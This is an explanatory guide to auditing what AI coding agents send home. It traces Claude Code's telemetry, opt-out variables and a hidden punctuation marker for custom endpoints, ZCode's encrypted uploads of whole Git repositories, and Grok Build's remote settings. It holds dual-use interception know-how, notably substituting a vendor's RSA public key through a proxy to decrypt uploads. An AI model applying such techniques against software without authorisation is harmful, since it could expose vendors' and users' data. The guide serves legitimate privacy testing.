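A minifier makes JavaScript smaller by deleting comments and spaces and giving functions and variables very short names. It must keep any text that another system has to recognise, so server addresses, header names, event names and environment variables normally survive. Rakutko's *How Claude Code tracks your coding sessions* quotes a function called XQ1 from the shipped program. The name is meaningless, but the function reads an environment variable called CLAUDE_CODE_ENHANCED_TELEMETRY_BETA, which makes its purpose fairly clear.

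Claude Code is written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript in which programmers can declare what kind of value a function accepts. The compiler checks these declarations and then removes them, so nobody can find them in the shipped program. According to zhanghandong's *Observability Engineering*, one such declaration makes the function that records telemetry accept numbers and true-or-false values but reject text, unless the programmer labels the text AnalyticsMetadata_I_VERIFIED_THIS_IS_NOT_CODE_OR_FILEPATHS.

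A search can also miss text that the programmer split up or encoded. *What Anthropic's leaked Claude Code source code has revealed* explains that Claude Code's source spells "capybara" as a series of character codes because Anthropic scans its releases for internal model names, including "capybara". A server address could be hidden in the same way, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence.

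### Tracing an upload backwards

Searching the code for "upload" only finds places that might send user data. For each one, the tester starts at the network call and works backwards to find what builds the payload, which condition allows the call, which setting controls that condition, and what starts the process.

This invented fragment comes from Plover, an imaginary coding agent, after reformatting. The function r, defined elsewhere, reads a file from disk.

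```js
const s = { theme: "dark", workspaceUpload: false };

function a(e) {
  return fetch("https://api.plover.example/v1/upload", { method: "POST", body: e });
}
function b(e) {
  return JSON.stringify(e.files.map((f) => ({ path: f.path, text: r(f.path) })));
}
function c(e) {
  if (s.workspaceUpload) a(b(e));
}
p.on("session_end", c);
```

1. Network call: function a sends whatever it receives to /v1/upload.
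2. Payload: function b supplies it, and collects the path and full text of every file on a list.
3. Condition: function c starts the upload only if s.workspaceUpload is true.
4. Setting: the first line makes it false. A search for "workspaceUpload" finds only that line and the check in c.
5. Trigger: the end of a session starts c, which finds the value false and stops.

Someone who stopped after the second step would report that Plover uploads every file. Searching for the setting's name isn't enough for the fourth step, because code can change a setting without naming it. For example, "Object.assign(s, x)" copies every value in x into s. If x came from a configuration file, the user could turn the upload on, and if it came from the vendor's server, the vendor could. A plain text search for s doesn't help, because minified programs reuse that letter for hundreds of variables, but the "find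 all references" command in a code editor lists only the uses of this one.

If that also finds nothing, the tester can report that this version of Plover contains code for uploading project files, but that they found nothing in the program that turns it on.

### The Claude Code source leak

On 30 March 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm with a source map included, according to *Inside Claude Code*. A source map links minified code to the original so that programmers can find errors. teiss' *Anthropic accidentally leaks Claude Code source via packaging error* reports that this one was about 60 MB and contained the original source text, so anyone who downloaded it could rebuild roughly 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code source code leaked* (2026) suggests that someone forgot to exclude map files from the release. Nolan's *Anthropic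 mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026) reports that Anthropic called it a packaging mistake and said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. A similar mistake had exposed an early version of Claude Code in February 2025.

The leak gave analysts the comments, original names and type definitions that minification removes. It included only the client code, so it revealed little about what Anthropic's servers do with the data.

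A tester doesn't need the leaked copy, because much of the same information is in the official program. minzique's *How Claude Code actually works* recovered about 3,000 JavaScript modules from the executable of version 2.1.81, along with its addresses, header names and environment variables. Looking for a leaked copy is also risky. Trend Micro found that malicious GitHub repositories appeared in search results within 24 hours of the news.

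### Where Claude Code's telemetry went

The leaked client sent its events in batches to api.anthropic.com every ten seconds, or sooner if 200 had built up. The older version in Pye's test sent most events separately, so anyone repeating that test should expect fewer, larger requests.

Rakutko lists four services that the client contacts. GrowthBook supplies remote settings, Anthropic's event log receives almost all the telemetry, and Datadog can receive a small part of it. A separate Anthropic metrics service is only for organisations that opt in.

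minzique also lists the address cdn.growthbook.io, but a comment in the leaked code indicates that GrowthBook's settings came through api.anthropic.com, as Rakutko says. Version 2.1.81 may have worked differently, or the address may have been an unused default. Only a recording could show whether the client ever contacted it.

*What Anthropic's leaked Claude Code source code has revealed* traces which identifiers went where:

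| Identifier | Anthropic | Datadog |
|---|---|---|
| Random device ID, stored on the user's disk | Yes | No, only a number from 0 to 29 derived from it |
| Session ID | Yes | Yes |
| Email address, account ID and organisation ID | Only for people signed in with a Claude account | No |
| Subscription type | Yes | Yes |
| GitHub's numeric IDs for the user and repository | Only in automated GitHub jobs | No |

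The leaked code supports the main division. The file that sends events to Anthropic calls a function to attach the user's details, and the Datadog file doesn't call that function directly.

Events also carried part of a SHA-256 hash of the repository's address. openedclaude's *Telemetry, Privacy & Operational Control* points out that this doesn't make the repository anonymous, because anyone who already knows the address can compute the same hash and look for a match.

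### Whether it included prompts or code

Rakutko found that the client replaced the text of prompts with a placeholder before recording them. It did record each prompt's length, and whether the prompt contained swearing or phrases such as "this sucks". When the agent read or edited a file, the event contained hashes of the path and contents. None of this is source code, but some readable details got through:

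- the first word of each shell command, such as "./deploy-prod.sh"
- the addresses of outside tool servers that the user had connected
- the address in ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, if the user had set one
- long error messages, which could contain pieces of paths or commands

The first item seems to conflict with Anthropic's documentation, which says that telemetry contains no file paths, because "./deploy-prod.sh" is a short file path. zhanghandong writes that the type system guarantees that telemetry contains no file paths, but the label only makes a programmer state that they have checked. A tester could name a script with a unique marker, run it, and search the telemetry for that marker.

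The analyses also disagree about tool inputs, the commands and edits the model requests. *Telemetry & Privacy Analysis*, which examined version 2.1.88, says the client logs them in shortened form by default. Rakutko lists only each tool's name, duration and result size, plus that first word. Neither quotes enough code to settle the question. It matters because a shortened edit could still contain source code. Testing with a marker near the start of a small edit would settle it for the version tested.

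Some of the confusion comes from OpenTelemetry, a common telemetry standard that Claude Code uses both for events sent to Anthropic and for exports to an employer's systems. According to a comment in the leaked code, Anthropic keeps the two separate. *Telemetry & Privacy Analysis* calls the variable OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS a "backdoor" because it enables full logging of tool inputs, but the user or their employer has to set it. Rakutko likewise found that Anthropic cannot remotely turn on logging of prompt text.

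### Why the counts disagree

Published counts of Claude Code's event types range from "100+" to 1,282. The lowest comes from vijaychauhanseo, in *I reverse engineered Claude Code*.

| Analysis | Version and material | Count |
|---|---|---|
| minzique | 2.1.81, executable | 784 names beginning "tengu_", mostly events |
| vijaychauhanseo | 2.1.85, executable | More than 100 event types |
| Rakutko | Executable of unstated version, checked against the leaked source | 838 event types |
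| zhanghandong | Restored source, presumably 2.1.88 | More than 860 events |
| Bustamante | 2.1.214, executable | 1,282 event names |

"More than 100" is consistent with all the other counts. Those counts differ partly because Anthropic kept adding events and partly because people counted in different ways. Anthropic uses the prefix "tengu_" for remote settings as well as events, so a search for it includes some names that aren't events. The search also misses some events, including seven approved for Datadog that begin with "chrome_bridge_". The increase from 784 to 1,282 is therefore not a precise measure of growth.

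A high count of event types doesn't mean that the client sends a lot of data, either. Rakutko found seven just for renewing a login.

The counts of events approved for Datadog are easier to reconcile. *Telemetry & Privacy Analysis* and openedclaude both give 64, Rakutko gives about 44, and zhanghandong gives about 38 in one place and about 60 in another. The list in *services/analytics/datadog.ts*, a copy of the leaked file, has 44 names. It occupies lines 19 to 64, so the figure of 64 probably comes from the number of its last line. Two analyses that share such an odd mistake may not be independent, so their agreement on other points deserves less weight.

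### Tracing the opt-out

*Telemetry & Privacy Analysis* and openedclaude also agree that people who use Anthropic's own service cannot turn off event logging and still use the product fully. Both quote the function that permits logging, but neither follows the condition to its source. The leaked files contain the whole chain:

1. In *source dump of claude code*, the client logs events unless a function called isAnalyticsDisabled returns true.
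2. That function returns true in test environments, for customers of certain other cloud providers, and when the "privacy level" is "no-telemetry" or "essential-traffic".
3. The level becomes "no-telemetry" if DISABLE_TELEMETRY has a value, and "essential-traffic" if CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC has one.

Users could therefore turn off event logging with either variable, and Anthropic had documented the first in 2025. The critics may still be right that the settings screen had no switch for it.

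In the third step, the function checks only whether the variable has a value, so in this version DISABLE_TELEMETRY=0 turns telemetry off just as DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1 does. A tester who set it to 0 to leave telemetry on would record none and might conclude that the client never sends any.

Another guide, *Analytics & Telemetry*, recommends CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1. The function doesn't check that variable, so anyone who followed the advice probably kept sending data. Rakutko found that the client ignored DO_NOT_TRACK, a variable that turns off tracking in many programs. Anthropic's later documentation says that DO_NOT_TRACK turns off the feedback survey, so Rakutko's finding may no longer hold.

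Opting out may reduce how much text the model can consider at once. *What Anthropic's leaked Claude Code source code has revealed* cites a bug report that setting either variable also removes access to the largest context window. A possible reason is that the client stops fetching remote settings when event logging is off, so features that depend on those settings may fall back to their defaults. A second bug report says that on Windows the client kept sending OpenTelemetry data every 30 seconds after an opt-out. The code described above makes no exception for Windows, and the data could have been going to an employer's system, so the claim needs to be checked with a traffic test.

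### Dormant code and active code

Leaked source can make a program look more intrusive than it is, because it includes code that ordinary users can't run. openedclaude describes three ways in which Anthropic restricts a feature:

- The build process removes the code, so it is in the source but not in the program that users install.
- The program checks whether the user works for Anthropic.
- A remote setting turns the feature on or off.

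Rakutko found code that offers to share a session's transcript when the user seems frustrated, but the version for outside users replaces that code with functions that do nothing. A tester can check whether the installed program contains the feature by searching it for a distinctive phrase from the feature.

The Datadog connection is an example of the third kind. Rakutko describes it as off by default, but the client uses that default only when the server doesn't supply another value. Speedscale had already recorded an earlier version sending events to Datadog, and Hunterbrook's *Datadog's Big New Customer* reports that the setting was on in one user's configuration. The code alone couldn't have shown that the connection was in use.

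Code that looks alarming can also be active but keep most of its data on the user's machine. Claude Code's /insights command uses a model to rate past sessions on a scale from "frustrated" to "delighted". Rakutko found that the command runs only when the user types it, that it saves the ratings on the user's disk, and that no telemetry event includes them. The client does have to send the transcripts to the model to get the ratings, so Rakutko slightly overstates the case in concluding that the data stays on the machine.

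Reading the code is much better than watching traffic for finding uploads that are rarely triggered. Rakutko describes a team memory feature that uploads the full text of shared notes whenever they change, up to 200 files of 250 KB each, and skips files that seem to contain secrets. A tester working alone might never trigger it. The client also saves telemetry that it failed to send and, according to a comment that zhanghandong quotes, retries during later runs "of this session". A tester who blocked the network and then started a new session could miss the retry.

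The application's code reveals which phrases set off the frustration signal and the true-or-false value that the client sends, but not what Anthropic does with that value. In Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that the use of such a signal is "a separate governance question", since a company can collect it for one purpose and later use it for another.

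### Using language models to read code

A person would need weeks to read 24 MB of minified JavaScript, so many analysts now give the job to a language model. Bustamante used Kimi K3 to inspect Claude Code 2.1.214, having heard the model was less restrictive than Anthropic's Fable. Kimi K3 ran the tools, then divided the recovered text among three copies of itself. One looked at permissions, one at logins, and one at telemetry, remote settings and hidden features. The work took about an hour, and Kimi K3 also wrote the article.

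The coordinating model treated the copies' reports as unproven and searched the program again for each main finding. This is a good way to catch invented quotations, and the article prints several of the commands so that readers can repeat them. The check is less likely to catch misreadings, because the same model did both the analysis and the check, and it could misinterpret a phrase that is in the program.

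The article states that the client derives the machine's identity from IOPlatformUUID, a permanent identifier in Mac hardware. In the leaked version, the device ID was a random string that the user could reset by editing a file. Anthropic may have changed this between versions, which would matter because a hardware identifier is harder to reset. But the name "IOPlatformUUID" might instead come from a library that telemetry never uses, like the Amazon storage code in Grok Build. To find out, someone would have to trace the identifier from the function that reads it to a network call.

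The same applies to any finding from a model. The tester should locate the quoted code in their own copy, trace the conditions around it, and try to trigger it while recording traffic. minzique combined these methods, capturing live requests where the code alone wasn't enough. It also helps when authors separate what they saw from what they inferred. vijaychauhanseo labels each claim as one or the other, and Bustamante's article marks one of its security findings as a hypothesis.

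### Licences and the law

A program isn't open source just because people can read its code. bits-bytes-nn's *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) notes that Claude Code comes under Anthropic's commercial terms, and the leak didn't change that. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that Anthropic had sent a takedown notice before the leak, after outside developers reverse-engineered the program. The rules on reverse engineering vary by country and by licence, so a tester should read the product's terms before starting. To let other people check a finding without redistributing the vendor's code, the tester can publish the version, the file's hash, the search commands and a few relevant lines.

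## Two cases that traffic capture alone would not have explained

A tester can decrypt all of an application's traffic and still not understand it. ZCode, a desktop coding agent from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), encrypted copies of users' projects before uploading them, so a recording of the traffic would have shown only unreadable bytes. Claude Code put information about some users' setups into the punctuation of a sentence that gave the date, which few people reading a recording would have noticed. In both cases, the explanation came from files on the user's computer.

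### A 313 MB file waiting for upload

In September 2026, a ZCode user who writes as ferstar was clearing space on a laptop and found that the folder ~/.zcode took up more than 700 MB. ferstar (2026), in *Inside ZCode*, traces much of that to a 313 MB encrypted file in a subfolder named v2/checkpoints. A small readable file beside it contained:

- the path of a commercial project that ferstar was working on
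- the project's size before packing (345,549,173 bytes) and after packing and encryption (313,070,842 bytes)
- the label "baseline", which ferstar took to mean a full copy
- a failure count of 564

The ZCode client had packed up the project without its dependencies, failed 564 times to upload it, and kept the file for another attempt. This is good evidence that ZCode tried to send the project, but also evidence that this copy never arrived. Stan (2026) reports the 564 failures in *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded*, but the article's summary line states that ZCode uploaded the 313 MB snapshot.

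Several reports also state that the file never left the computer. That is probably true, but the number of failed uploads can't establish it, because an upload can fail before the client sends anything or after it has sent most of the file. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ для программистов тайно отправлял их проекты в облако*, identifies the affected version as 3.12.3 and attributes the failures to a size limit. ZCode's server gave the client a maximum size before each upload, so the client may have compared the file's size with that limit and stopped. If it had sent the whole file every time, the attempts would have added up to about 177 GB, which should be visible in an internet provider's usage figures.

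### What the file contained and where it was going

ferstar couldn't decrypt the file, but the client had also saved a plain-text inventory listing 42,411 files. Tokenstead's *ZCode uploads your git history; Z.ai holds the only key* reproduces ferstar's breakdown by size:

| Part of the project | Share | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Local copies of large files (Git LFS cache) | 56.8% | 196.1 MB |
| Stored history (Git objects) | 29.6% | 102.2 MB |
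| Current code and documents | 13.4% | 46.2 MB |
| Git's logs | 0.2% | 0.6 MB |

Git data made up 86.6% of the snapshot. The four rows total 345.1 MB, almost exactly the project size recorded beside the encrypted file, so the inventory very likely describes that file.

ZCode copied the whole .git folder, which holds more than the committed history in Grok Build's Git bundles. The folder's logs record where each branch used to point, and can lead to commits that the programmer discarded before sharing the project. DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026) adds that the folder's configuration file can reveal internal hostnames and that a snapshot can include the names of branches the user never published. It also notes that ZCode's privacy policy covered text, files and code that users submitted in a conversation, but didn't mention copying whole projects in the background.

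The client's logs didn't include an upload address, so ferstar unpacked its app.asar archive and reconstructed the route from the code:

1. The client asks zcode.z.ai for permission to upload a snapshot.
2. The server replies with an ID, a maximum size, an encryption key, and temporary credentials for storage at Alibaba Cloud.
3. The client packs the project into a compressed archive and encrypts it.
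4. The client sends the archive directly to Alibaba Cloud.
5. Alibaba Cloud notifies Z.ai's server that the archive has arrived.

ferstar also found that the running client kept connections open to zcode.z.ai and to two Alibaba storage servers. These fit the reconstruction but don't show what the client sent. If the client did stop at the size limit, even a complete recording on ferstar's laptop might have shown nothing except repeated small requests for permission.

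### Why decrypting the connection would not have been enough

ZCode used envelope encryption, which combines two kinds of key. A symmetric key both encrypts and decrypts. A public key only encrypts, and the data can then be read only with the matching private key. The process works like this:

1. The client creates a random symmetric key for one archive.
2. It encrypts the archive with that key, using a method called AES-256-CTR.
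3. It encrypts the symmetric key with the RSA public key that Z.ai's server supplied. This is called wrapping the key.
4. It stores or sends the encrypted archive together with the wrapped key.
5. Someone with the RSA private key can unwrap the symmetric key and use it to decrypt the archive.

Programs combine the two because RSA can't encrypt large files directly. With a typical 2,048-bit key and the settings ZCode used, RSA can encrypt at most 190 bytes at a time, which is enough for a 32-byte symmetric key.

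Once the client has discarded the symmetric key, it can't open its own archive. ferstar tried every private key on the laptop and none worked. That alone is weak evidence that the matching private key isn't on the laptop, but the code supports the same conclusion, because the client received only the public key.

TLS then encrypts the archive a second time on its way to Alibaba Cloud. An intercepting proxy removes only that outer layer, so the tester would see the destination, size and time of the upload, but the body would still be encrypted. Unpacking and decoding the request would not reveal a planted marker, even though the client had sent the file containing it.

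Encrypting data with AES in CTR mode doesn't change its size, so the tester can still pack the same folder with the same exclusions and check whether the result is the same size as the encrypted data. A match is decent evidence about a large project, but it can't confirm that one small file was included.

A more direct method is to replace Z.ai's public key, which arrives over the network. The tester creates their own pair of RSA keys and sets the proxy to substitute their public key for Z.ai's. If the client accepts the replacement, the tester can unwrap the symmetric key from the recorded upload, decrypt the archive and search it for the marker. The server would then receive an archive that it couldn't open, so a write-up should say that the tester altered the server's reply. The tester could also edit the unpacked JavaScript to save each archive before encryption.

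### Did the server accept anything?

ferstar's large archive had failed to upload, so ferstar tested whether the server accepted snapshots by using a small public repository, which would reveal nothing private. Huxiu's *400人维权，智谱吞下苦果* (2026) reports that the server accepted a snapshot of 538 files, about 15 KB after compression and encryption. Three other outlets also report this result, but they all rely on ferstar, so they count as one observation.

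The snapshot is oddly small, at about 28 bytes per file. That is barely enough for the names and dates of 538 files, let alone their contents, and compressing Git's stored objects would save little space because they are already compressed. The snapshot may have listed 538 files but contained only recent changes, since the label "baseline" on the larger archive implies that ZCode also made other kinds. One of the figures could also be wrong. The test is therefore good evidence that Z.ai's server accepted snapshots, but weaker evidence that it received a complete Git history.

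Other evidence supports this. Stan reports that another blogger, Feng Ruohang, saw at least three files uploaded. Z.ai acknowledged that the feature could upload repository data, which is stronger evidence than any of the outside observations because the company could check its own records.

None of this shows how many private projects Z.ai received. Huxiu describes one company that believed ZCode had packed and uploaded code from nine private repositories, along with server credentials. Another, Taiyuan Chengming Technology, counted six affected workspaces, the largest with 410 MB of data. That is more than ferstar's project contained, so if the same size limit applied, ZCode may have packed that workspace repeatedly without ever uploading it. To find out whether their code was sent, users need records of successful uploads, because an archive on disk shows only that ZCode packed the files.

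The size limit also matters when designing a test. Large files of random data worked well for cereblab because they made Grok Build's uploads obvious, but the same method might have produced only failures with ZCode. A tester who doesn't know a program's limits should try both a very small project and a large one.

### What the switches controlled

ZCode had two settings that looked relevant, and ferstar traced both through the code. Tokenstead gives their internal names:

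| Switch | Internal name | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize Experience | optimizeAgentExperienceEnabled | Whether Z.ai could use the data for training |
| Repo Snapshot Indexing | repoSnapshotIndexingEnabled | Whether the server indexed snapshots it had received |

Neither switch stopped the client from packing or uploading the project. The client loaded the snapshot component every time it started, without checking the user's preferences, and needed only a valid login, so a tester who ran ZCode without signing in would have seen no snapshots.

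This finding comes mainly from reading the code, and ferstar could have missed a check elsewhere. Observed behaviour gives it some support, as Novaknown's *ZCode Could Send Your Git History to Z.AI* (2026) mentions public reports of the server accepting snapshots while the relevant setting appeared to be off. However, the users may not have restarted the program after changing the setting, as in the dispute over Trae. A more convincing test would turn the setting off, restart ZCode, submit a prompt in a new small project, and record both the new archive and the server's reply.

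Deleting the waiting archive didn't help for long either, because the client packed the project again within half an hour. ferstar solved this by locking the folder so that the client couldn't write to it.

### What the key reveals about the purpose

ferstar drew a strong conclusion from the encryption: "A key that only the server can use serves exactly one purpose". In ferstar's view, that purpose was to let the server read users' code whenever it wanted. If Z.ai had built the feature so that users could undo changes or synchronise their computers, the keys would have been on those computers.

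A program that can't decrypt a snapshot can't restore the user's files from it without help from the server, so these snapshots were useless as purely local backups. The design also shows that Z.ai meant its servers to be able to read them.

But the servers could have read the files even without the client's added encryption, because TLS protects data only on the way to its destination. The added encryption mainly stopped others from reading the files, including Alibaba Cloud and anyone who copied them from its storage. Companies often encrypt data for that reason when they store it with someone else. Here it also stopped the user from checking what the client had packed.

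The key therefore doesn't show what the snapshots were for. Z.ai would have needed to read the code either to train a model on it or to write documentation about it. A synchronisation service could also work this way, with the server decrypting the snapshot and returning the files. The timing and frequency of the client's snapshots are better evidence of their purpose.

### Z.ai's explanation and changes

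Z.ai apologised in its official user group on 18 September, the day ferstar's article appeared. ifeng's *智谱ZCode就代码库数据上传致歉* (2026) summarises the statement. Z.ai attributed the uploads to "codebase indexing", a feature that supported restoring earlier points in a session, reverting to previous versions, and Repo Wiki, which writes a guide to a project. Generating a wiki page could upload repository data, which Z.ai said it destroyed as soon as the page was ready. The feature was on by default at launch. Z.ai said the problem was already fixed and gave every user an extra reset of their weekly usage limit.

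The explanation accounts for some of what ferstar found. A tool that lets users undo an agent's edits has good reason to save the project before each prompt, as ZCode did, but those copies could have stayed on the user's computer. Writing a wiki on a server does require an upload, but according to Novaknown, ZCode's documentation described users starting one by clicking "Generate wiki". DoNews reports that ferstar's logs showed as many as 62 captures in one session. A capture isn't necessarily an upload, and the wiki may have updated itself after each task, but the statement didn't explain why a snapshot made before an ordinary prompt was waiting for upload.

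It didn't explain the Git data either. According to DoNews, by the evening of 18 September Z.ai stated in its documentation that Repo Wiki didn't read .git files and sent only filtered code. ferstar's inventory shows this was not true of the snapshots made by the version on that laptop. The documentation may have described a newer version, or only the step that wrote the wiki.

Z.ai released version 3.14.0 the next day. *智谱ZCode“偷传代码”风波* (古月, 2026) quotes the release's change log as fixing "abnormal" uploads by the wiki feature, and reports that some users had still detected uploads after the apology. If there was an earlier fix, it must have been on the server, because the release that removed the code from the client had not yet come out. Calling the uploads abnormal also fits poorly with the company's first statement, which, as Stan points out, described something Z.ai had built and switched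 on.

On 21 September, Z.ai published a second statement, which 杨 (2026) reproduces in full in *智谱 ZCode 官宣开源*. Z.ai apologised again, thanked the developers who had found the problem, and promised rewards for future reports. It had removed Repo Wiki and the code that created and uploaded snapshots, and it published ZCode's source. It also said that it had kept none of the uploaded code and had never trained on it. Two outside organisations, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the security firm NSFOCUS, examined version 3.14.0 and the emptied storage area on Z.ai's behalf. *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026) reports that ferstar checked the published code and confirmed that the upload function was gone.

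### The date line in Claude Code

Like other coding agents, Claude Code sends the model a sentence giving the date. At the end of June 2026, *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) described a function in version 2.1.196 that could change the punctuation of that sentence. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

The function did nothing unless the user had set ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL to an address other than api.anthropic.com. If they had, it compared the hostname with two lists. One had 147 domains, including large Chinese companies and services that appeared to resell access to Claude. The other had 11 keywords, such as "deepseek", "moonshot" and "zhipu", that pointed to Chinese AI companies, including the maker of ZCode. The result determined which of four similar characters the client put in the word "Today's":

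| Server's hostname | Character | Unicode number |
|---|---|---|
| On neither list | ' | U+0027 |
| Matches a listed domain | ’ | U+2019 |
| Contains a keyword | ʼ | U+02BC |
| Matches both lists | ʹ | U+02B9 |

The function then checked the computer's time zone, and if it was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, the client wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. Schmalbach reproduced the function's output for five set-ups. With the hostname deepseek.cn and the Shanghai time zone, the line became "Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30."

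The choice among four apostrophes carries two bits of information and the choice of separator carries one more, which makes eight combinations. The ordinary combination, a plain apostrophe with hyphens, is ambiguous because it appears both for everyone who uses Anthropic's own address and for people outside those time zones whose custom server matches neither list. Any of the other seven reveals that the user has set a custom address.

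A match didn't mean the user was doing anything wrong. The domain list contained the entry "cn", which matched every hostname ending in .cn, including a foreign company's gateway in China. The keyword check searched the whole hostname, so a university server named after the minimax algorithm would have matched "minimax", which is also the name of a Chinese AI company.

Anthropic lightly disguised both lists. It combined each byte with the number 91 using XOR, an operation that reverses itself when repeated, and then encoded the result in base64. The first three characters of the domain list, "cn,", become "85w" after XOR and "ODV3" in base64. This is easy to undo, but a search of the program for "baidu.com" would not have found the entry in this list.

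A recording of the traffic would have contained the whole altered sentence, but a tester would have had to notice that one apostrophe was slightly different and then guess that it depended on the server's hostname. Reconstructing the rule from traffic alone would have taken many experiments with hostnames, whereas the code shows it in a few lines.

The code that Thereallo quotes also adds the user's email address to the model's context in plain text, if the client has it. The address identifies a person much more directly than three bits about their set-up, and if the user has chosen a custom server, that server receives it too.

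### Who was affected, and what Anthropic learned

The code that Thereallo published shows that Claude Code didn't mark everyone in China, although some descriptions of the discovery made it sound that way. The function stops before it uses the time zone if the user hasn't set a custom address, so someone in Shanghai who used Anthropic's own address got the ordinary sentence. Schmalbach found that the function didn't look up the computer's public IP address, inspect its network connections or list VPN programs, although some descriptions made it sound as if Claude Code detected VPNs.

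Schmalbach also compared versions and found that the function was absent from 2.1.90 but present in 2.1.91, 2.1.92 and 2.1.196. The Claude Code source that leaked in March was version 2.1.88, so reading it would not have revealed the function. Reports differ on when Anthropic removed the marker, and these two analyses can't settle that because both stop at 2.1.196. To find out, someone would have to unpack the later releases and check which code builds the date line.

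The two analyses appear to be independent. Thereallo examined an installed program signed by Anthropic, while Schmalbach examined the Linux package. Both quote the same structure with different minified function names, as one would expect from two builds of the same code. Neither captured a marked request on the network. Thereallo's computer had no custom address set, and Schmalbach ran the function locally.

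It is also uncertain how often Anthropic received the information. The client sent the marked prompt to the custom server, not to api.anthropic.com. If that server belonged to a reseller that forwarded prompts to Anthropic unchanged, Anthropic would have received the marker. If it ran another company's model, only that company would have received the marker. Schmalbach therefore did not claim that every marked request reached Anthropic, and called the feature "covert route fingerprinting" instead of spyware.

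Anthropic said the marker was an experiment against unauthorised resale and distillation (training one model on another's answers). The lists support this, since they include both apparent resellers and companies that train competing models. It would also explain why the marker was hidden in the prompt, because a reseller can block telemetry but has to forward the prompt to get an answer.

Thereallo accepted that Anthropic had a reason to look for resellers, but argued that it should have used a documented telemetry field. Thereallo also argued that a serious reseller could evade the marker by changing a hostname, so it would mostly catch ordinary developers with unusual set-ups. The evasion argument is weakened by the fact that resellers had to know about the marker before they could avoid it, and it had been in the program for up to three months before these analyses appeared. A documented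 field would have been much easier to remove. The objection about trust is harder to answer, because users who find that a vendor has hidden one signal in a prompt have less reason to believe its description of everything else the client sends.

### When the test changes the behaviour

The marker depended on the same variable that many testers use to redirect Claude Code's traffic. A tester who set ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL to record model requests would have turned on a function that was inactive in a normal installation. The code predicts these results for version 2.1.196:

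| How the tester records traffic | Computer set to Berlin time | Computer set to Shanghai time |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy, with no custom server address | Ordinary line | Ordinary line |
| Custom address pointing to the same computer | Ordinary line | Slashes in the date |
| Custom address with a listed domain | Different apostrophe | Different apostrophe and slashes |

Two careful testers could therefore have disagreed about the same version. The one in Shanghai might have reported that Claude Code marks Chinese users, even though the slashes appeared only because of the test set-up. The one in Berlin would have seen nothing with either of the first two methods and might have concluded that the marker didn't exist.

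A tester can safely observe the apostrophe change by editing the hosts file, which sets the address a computer uses for a given hostname. If the file points proxyai.com, one of the listed domains, to the tester's own computer, Claude Code detects a listed hostname but sends the request to a local recording program. The tester can then change the time zone separately and compare the date lines byte by byte, since the apostrophes look identical in some fonts.

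The same problem can occur with other settings. For example, Claude Code skips a startup request when it finds an HTTP proxy. Virtual machines often use a different time zone from the tester's computer. With ZCode, locking the snapshot folder to protect a project would also have prevented the behaviour a tester wanted to observe.

As a precaution, testers can search the client's code for every environment variable that the test uses. Anthropic had disguised the lists but not the name ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, so a tester who checked each place where the program read that variable would have found the function that altered the date.

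Another precaution is to record the same task in two ways, for example with a substitute server address and with a transparent proxy that leaves the client's settings alone. Session identifiers and timestamps will differ anyway, and the model's answers may too, so the first model request, sent before any reply, is the best one to compare. If a difference appears every time with one method and never with the other, the recording method is probably causing it. Matching requests are less conclusive, since both set-ups may share a condition that affects the request, such as the time zone.

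## Why a finding can expire: remote settings, updates and published source

A tester can control the computer's time zone and the recording method, but the vendor controls other conditions. It can change a setting on its servers, release an update or change what a privacy command does, and any of these can make a correct finding outdated within days.

### How a remote setting changes an unchanged program

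A client with remote settings usually works like this:

1. When it starts, it asks the vendor's server for its settings and identifies the account and version.
2. The server chooses values for that account and returns them.
3. The client combines them with its built-in defaults and any values the user has set.
4. When the program reaches a feature that depends on a setting, it checks the value and either runs the feature or skips it.

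Vendors use remote settings to introduce a feature gradually or to stop a faulty one without waiting for everyone to update. Grok Build requested its settings from /v1/settings. During cereblab's audit, the reply set trace_upload_enabled to "true". The Hacker News reports that on 13 July 2026 the reply set it to "false" and disable_codebase_upload to "true", and version 0.2.93 stopped uploading repositories.

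The program file hadn't changed, so the cause was almost certainly on the server. Another developer, Peter Dedene, received the same setting, which makes it unlikely that SpaceXAI had switched off uploads for cereblab alone. But the company didn't say whether the change covered every account or was permanent. A separate analysis found the upload code still in version 0.2.99, so SpaceXAI could have restarted uploads from that version without an update.

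Users could guard against SpaceXAI reversing the remote setting by turning uploads off in Grok Build's configuration file. In comments on cereblab's audit, wetlink worked out that this file takes priority over remote settings. A user who had done nothing would lose protection after a reversal, but their network recordings from 13 July would look the same as those of a user who had turned uploads off in the file.

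wetlink wrote a script that tells the two situations apart. It fails if only the remote setting is keeping uploads off, and it also fails if it finds no record of the check. The second rule matters because an update might stop the client from writing that record, and a script that counted a missing record as a pass would then approve anything.

### What the /privacy command controlled

cereblab's finding that the /privacy command set retention, and didn't block what the client sent, came from a traffic test reported on 14 July. By then the server had already turned repository uploads off, so the test probably covered only the traffic that remained, mainly model requests. It couldn't show whether /privacy would have stopped a repository upload a week earlier. Other evidence suggests not. Dhravya's examination of the program found that the command changed a value called codingDataRetentionOptOut,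 which was separate from trace_upload_enabled. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5da6962e4adb* (2026), a summary of changes to the published source, also states that the command does not touch telemetry or trace_upload.

According to the same summary, dated 28 July, users could no longer type "opt-out" after /privacy and had to make the choice on a settings screen labelled "Coding data, retention, and training". On team accounts, only an administrator could change the setting. Instructions from two weeks earlier no longer worked. The source also changed while the version number stayed at 0.2.112, so a tester who reads the source should record the commit as well as the version number.

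### Claude Code's Datadog setting

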